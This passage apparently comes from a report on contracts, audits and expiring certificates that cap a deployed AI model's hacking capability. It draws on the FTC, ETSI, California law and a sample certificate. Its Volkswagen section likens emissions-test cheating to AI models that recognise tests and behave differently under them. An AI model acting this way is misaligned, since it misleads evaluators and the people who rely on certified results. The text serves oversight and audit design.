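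A developer may also have too little money to pay. In November 2026, for example, Crowell reported on the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI. In a bankruptcy, an employer with an ordinary claim for damages usually has to share whatever is left with other creditors. A bank guarantee avoids this because the bank pays the employer directly, but the developer will probably add the bank's fee to its price.

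Insurance can help too, if the policy covers AI. Legal 500's article on managing AI after approval advises companies to check their cyber and professional-liability policies for AI exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An employer that asks only whether the developer is insured may therefore be told yes even if the policy excludes AI.

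Insurance also weakens deterrence if the insurer pays the whole penalty. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so an insurer might pay for an accidental breach but not for a secret substitution. That exclusion preserves the developer's reason to keep its promise, but leaves the employer unpaid if the developer deliberately breaks it and then goes out of business. The bank guarantee should therefore cover deliberate breaches.

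### When a false public promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a developer whose public promises are deceptive, even if the people misled have no contract with the developer. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

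A promise about the future can be deceptive if the company didn't intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it, but a prediction isn't deceptive just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can also deceive customers by continuing to advertise a promise that it has stopped keeping. Anthropic announced its change to the RSP openly, which makes it harder to claim that the revision was deceptive. That claim would be easier to make against a developer that advertised that it never changed a model without notice while secretly doing so.

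In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests showed 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. A false claim about the limits of an AI system's capabilities would understate what the product can do rather than overstate it, but it could mislead a buyer in the same way.

In an older case, Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information out anyway, then changed its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original promise was false and that applying the new policy to information collected earlier was unfair. Under the 2004 settlement, the company gave up $4,608, the amount it had earned from renting out the information.

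That sum would deter nobody, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for customers. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, although some state laws allow similar claims. The FTC helps the employer mainly by making a broken promise more likely to be detected, because its investigators can demand internal records that a customer would never see. A liability cap in the developer's contract also doesn't bind the FTC. A company that violates an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

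States are adding their own rules. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its RSP, so customers should check which document a developer's legal duty applies to. Crowell reports that New York's attorney general announced a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety laws and provide technical expertise for investigations.

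### The certificate's line on remedies

The ninth line treats an unexpected test result, a reported mistake and a concealed breach differently:

> 9. If the assistant's score reaches 20% even though the developer has kept its promises, the employer may end the contract and the developer will refund the fees for the remaining months. If the developer breaks any of lines 2 to 8 and reports it within five business days of discovering it, it will refund the fees for the affected period. If the employer discovers the breach first, the developer will pay $3 million, unless it can show that it could not reasonably have known. It will also tell every other affected customer. A bank guarantee will cover the $3 million. The employer may refuse a new version of the model, and the developer will then keep the approved version running for at least 90 days. If the employer breaks line 2, it will tell the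 staff concerned and redo any affected decision without the ranking. These terms override the developer's standard terms, including its limits on liability.

The $3 million penalty deters a $2 million gain only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. It equals the price of the 24-month contract, so the employer would find it easier to defend in court than a $20 million penalty. The developer holds the records, so it has to show what it could have known. The lower cost of reporting a mistake gives it a reason to look for one.

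## Independent certificates that expire or can be revoked

So far only the developer and the employer have signed the certificate, and both have a stake in the test results. The developer wants to keep the contract, while an employer that regretted the purchase might welcome a score above 20%. An outside certifier has less reason to favour either result, as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result. It can also examine records that the developer wouldn't show a customer, and one certifier can do this for many customers.

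However, a certifier can't find a capability that no known testing method reveals, and a certificate doesn't prevent the developer from changing the system the next day.

### A product that passed its test

For model years 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. The software monitored speed, air pressure, engine running time and steering wheel position, since the wheel hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. If these matched a test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road, it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

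Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed again. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from ordinary roads, taken with portable equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found excessive emissions.

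US emissions approvals cover a single model year, so Volkswagen needed new ones for its 2016 cars. Regulators refused to issue them until the company explained its road-test results, and in September 2015 it admitted what it had done. The road tests exposed the discrepancy, but the regulators could insist on an explanation because Volkswagen had to renew its approvals.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, whereas some AI models recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, the certifier needs results from ordinary use as well as from the official test. The certifier could test the assistant by sending it hacking tasks disguised as office work, without warning and through staff accounts.

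### What happens if nobody acts

The simplest certificate covers only the date of the test. It costs little, but readers tend to treat it as current long afterward. Cloud computing has the same problem. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, nobody audits changes to a cloud provider's security practices until the next official check. If audits are annual and a change is equally likely at any time, the average wait is six months.

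Another design repeats the audit at set times or whenever something changes, and updates the system's status each time. This shortens the wait for an updated status, but the old one may stay in place if someone forgets to run the audit.

A time-limited authorisation ends unless someone renews it, so it fails safely if the certifier is overworked or the developer stops cooperating. Revocation is quicker than waiting for expiry, but somebody has to discover the problem, decide to act and tell everyone who relies on the certificate.

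The digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity are a useful precedent. Browsers have often failed to check whether a certificate has been revoked. In 2025 the industry body that sets the rules voted to cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Renewing them that often is practical because software does it automatically, but an AI capability test that takes hundreds of hours can't be repeated every 47 days at a reasonable price.

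### From a requirement to an updated status

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards organisation, describes the second design in detail. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises customer-support requests and drafts replies:

1. The developer turns the relevant laws into a requirement, in this case that no readable personal data may appear in the assistant's answers or logs.
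2. It chooses a metric and a threshold. Here the metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data, and the threshold is 0.5%.
3. It sets up the measurement. One program looks for names, and another looks for patterns such as email addresses and telephone numbers.
4. It sets the triggers. The scan runs every week and whenever the developer deploys a new version. A security anomaly or a drop in performance can also trigger an assessment.
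5. Software compares the result with the threshold and updates the status. In the example the result is 0.3%, so the system is "conformant".

A second example shows a failure. A retailer's AI system forecasts demand, and the developer checks daily whether current sales data still resembles the training data. It uses the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

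If cheap products go from half of all sales to three-quarters, the index is 0.25 × ln 1.5 − 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.27. ETSI's example has the same value and a limit of 0.20, so the system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and the developer has about a week to retrain it on recent data.

The threshold matters as much as the requirement. In the first example, the requirement forbids any personal data, but the metric's 0.5% threshold would allow 50 leaks in 10,000 outputs. The engineers chose that threshold partly because scanning tools raise false alarms, which is reasonable, but a customer who read only the requirement would expect something stricter. Under the specification, the audited organisation leads the work of turning requirements into metrics and thresholds, but outsiders review and approve the result at the start and after significant changes.

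ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software can renew or revoke automatically based on evidence it receives continuously. The developer is responsible for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly. If a system contains another company's component, the system's assessment can include the component's current status. This would help with the assistant's search tool, which its supplier might otherwise change without anyone noticing.

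Software can check some lines of the example certificate every minute, namely whether the digests match, whether the list of tools is the same and whether anyone has exceeded the token limit. It can't yet replace testers who spend 400 hours looking for better ways to bring out hacking skills.

ETSI presents this kind of continuous auditing as a way to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't mandate it. ETSI also expects future standards to require continuous assessment.

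### A permission that lapses

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a licence for each deployment of an AI system. An assessor gives the deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. The deployment gets a certificate only if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the regulator sets for that country and use. A high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. Suppose the threshold is 80 and the lowest of the five scores is 81 for human control. The deployment passes under the ordinary rule. In a safety-critical setting, the lower end of each score's confidence interval also has to exceed the threshold, so a control score of 81 ± 4 would fail.

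The certificate is a signed digital file that contains the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a hash of the evidence. A regulator or insurer could look up its current status. The certifier could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope, or if evidence is found to be inaccurate or the thresholds are tightened.

Saparning reports no trial, and the scheme depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested, including that assessors can measure alignment or social effects on a 100-point scale and reach similar scores. The paper also defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but its formula makes sense only if a high risk score means that the system is safe.

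The scheme also relies on hashes to expose fake audits. A matching hash shows that a report hasn't changed since it was hashed, but a report that was false from the start will also match its hash.

Insurers would be the main enforcers, by refusing to cover systems without a valid certificate. Saparning predicts that hospitals, ports and power grids will adopt the scheme first, in 2026 and 2027. Insurers would need evidence that the scores predict losses before using them to set premiums. The paper also predicts that the scoring system will earn "economic rents" once certificates become indispensable. That would give the certifier a financial reason to keep its largest clients certified.

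### Safety cases that show what a change undermines

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways, among other things. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of these rests on evidence or on further claims. A reader can see what evidence supports each conclusion, which is hard to do with a folder of test reports.

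The main claim in the example is that the assistant will stay below 20% on the hacking test. It depends on the 8% test result, on the running system being the one the testers examined, and on the testers' methods being about as good as anyone else's. If any of these fails, the claim loses its support, even if nobody has shown it to be false.

A safety case written as a document can be out of date as soon as the developer updates the system. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a safety case that software maintains. Each claim is a record with six parts: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. The evidence includes a hash of the exact model or dataset. For example, a record might state that an image classifier got 85% of answers right under a named type of attack, and give the hash of that classifier.

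Rules then determine what happens when developers change or combine components. Even if a dataset appears to contain no personal data, a model trained on it needs a different claim, about how well it resists attempts to extract its training data. Another rule makes one claim depend on others. For example, a system that answers questions from documents could count as truthful only if the documents are accurate and it finds the right ones often enough. If either condition fails, the software can block the release. Zhao built a prototype that did this for such a system.

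Applied to the assistant, such a safety case would separate the effects of different events:

| Event | Claim that loses support | Claims that still stand |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier updates the search tool | The running system is the one tested, and so the ceiling | The 8% result, the permitted uses |
| Someone publishes a better elicitation method | The ceiling | The 8% result, the match with the tested system |
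| A tester's log proves to be false | The 8% result, and so the ceiling | The match with the tested system |
| A manager ranks staff | The permitted uses | The ceiling |

Hashes would detect the updated search tool automatically if they covered it. They would not detect the other events, because a new elicitation method changes no file, and a false log keeps its original hash. Someone has to watch for such events and mark the affected claims.

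The rules for combining components' scores also need care. In one of Zhao's examples, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the combination gets the lower score, 0.6. An equivalent rule for hacking ability would give the combination the higher of its components' scores, but that score could still be too low for tools that enable more hacking together than separately, such as a browser and a tool for running code.

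### What certifiers offer in late 2026

The British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards and certification body, announced three assessment schemes on 14 October, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One, a pilot, covers high-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act. BSI doesn't yet have the official status to issue the certificates the Act requires, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare.

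The second one tests finished applications built on language models, including the company's own data, prompts and guardrails. The customer receives an evaluation, which can cover, for example, whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. This is the closest of the three to what the employer needs, but it measures how well an application does its intended job, and the employer needs an upper limit on something the assistant isn't supposed to do.

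The third scheme examines how a company manages the risks of one product, and companies that pass receive a certificate and a BSI mark. BSI also certifies whole organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An organisation with excellent procedures can still release a model that exceeds a particular limit. Biometric Update advises buyers to ask what the assessor examined, which requirements the assessor used, and who will recognise the certificate.

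#### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, a state agency is due to open a registry for these auditors in 2027, and they must register from 1 January 2029. They must also describe the limitations of each audit and keep their reports for at least ten years.

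Auditors may not accept an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the audited company may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state will be able to suspend or end an auditor's designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. The law creates no approval for AI systems that the state could withdraw.

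CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill under which private bodies would have certified AI models and revoked the certification of any that stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have applied only if the certificate was valid at the time of the injury, giving developers a strong reason to keep it current.

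Legislators removed both the certification and the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can consider the audit and still hold the developer liable. That seems fairer to injured people, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring AI developers to undergo annual audits starting in 2028. A developer could still release a new model the day after an audit and not be audited again for almost a year.

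#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could see a change before release, when it is still easy to stop. But both commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who works with a company's staff every day may come to share their view of which risks matter.

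California may eventually add a legal basis. According to Mondaq, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state agency to report by 16 November on whether placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies would be feasible and effective. The order also covers independent checks of those companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Whether it covers later changes |
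|---|---|---|
| BSI, biometric pilot | A particular system and its maker's quality management | Under the AI Act, a substantial modification needs a new assessment |
| BSI, language-model test | A particular application | No automatic retest announced |
| BSI, risk management | The process for managing one product's risks | No automatic retest announced |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Covers its procedures for making changes, not each change |
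| California's laws | The auditors, who in turn examine a company's controls | No repeat audit required |
| Illinois's law | A developer | At the next annual audit |
| Embedded evaluators | A developer's work in progress | Yes, for as long as the company lets them in |

None of these arrangements would certify the employer's assistant for 24 months, so the two parties have to hire a certifier and write its terms themselves.

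### Objections to outside certifiers

Certifiers usually get their income from the companies they examine, so a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one even if no fee depends on a particular result. BSI supports its schemes with research in which 67% of business leaders said outside validation would make them trust AI tools more. This suggests there is demand for certificates, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

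An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues had some factories' auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same arrangements would work for AI auditors, although hacking skill is harder to measure than smoke.

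Certifiers also depend on the developer for access. A developer can withhold the version without filters, limit the time available or insist on approving the report, as OpenAI could with METR's. The certifier's best response is to refuse to sign, but it can afford to refuse only if it is paid either way. The contract should therefore specify what access the developer must give and treat a refusal to give it as a reason to suspend the certificate. Protecting the developer's trade secrets is a legitimate concern, which line 4 addresses by keeping the tests on the developer's computers.

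Testing is also slow. Two testers need five weeks for 400 hours of work, so a developer that released a new model every month would release the next one before its certifier had finished testing the last. That is a good reason not to promise continuous certification of a company's newest model. The delay matters less to the employer, which needs one stable version for drafting letters and can wait for a tested successor. Automatic checks can run between full tests, provided nobody presents them as a substitute.

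A certificate can also outlast the evidence behind it. Suppose a certifier renews the assistant's certificate in month 12 by confirming that the digests haven't changed. The renewal would look new, but the capability evidence would be a year old, and elicitation methods would have improved since then. The parties can prevent this by counting the certificate's validity period from the last full test instead of the last signature.

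Expiry dates can do harm too. If the certifier is late, 5,000 people could lose a tool that has nothing wrong with it, and the employer will be tempted to extend the certificate without a test. A short grace period reduces this pressure. A certifier will also be more willing to suspend a certificate if doing so cuts off only the assistant's access to staff files and leaves the rest of it running.

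### The certificate's line on expiry and revocation

The tenth line brings in the outside certifier:

> 10. The developer and the employer will agree on five certifiers and draw one at random for each full test. They will share a fixed fee and pay it before the test. The certifier may publish its conclusions without their consent, but not trade secrets. This certificate ends on 1 December 2028, or earlier if seven months pass without a full test in which the assistant scores below 20%. The certifier will run the full test in months 6, 12 and 18, and whenever lines 3, 5, 7 or 8 require it. It will also run it within 60 days if a newly published method raises a similar model's score by five points or more. It will suspend the certificate if a test is more than 30 days late or the developer refuses access. It will revoke the certificate if the score reaches 20%, or if the developer falsified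 evidence or concealed a breach. The assistant will have no access to the employer's files while the certificate is suspended or after it ends.

If the employer breaks line 2, the certifier does not revoke the certificate, because its capability claim still holds. The auditor in line 2 reports the breach to staff representatives, and the employer owes the remedies in line 9.

The three scheduled tests would take up to 1,200 person-hours. At $200 an hour, they would cost up to $240,000, or 8% of the $3 million contract price. If ten customers used the same version with the same harness and tools, one certifier could test it for all of them, and the cost per contract would fall to at most $24,000.
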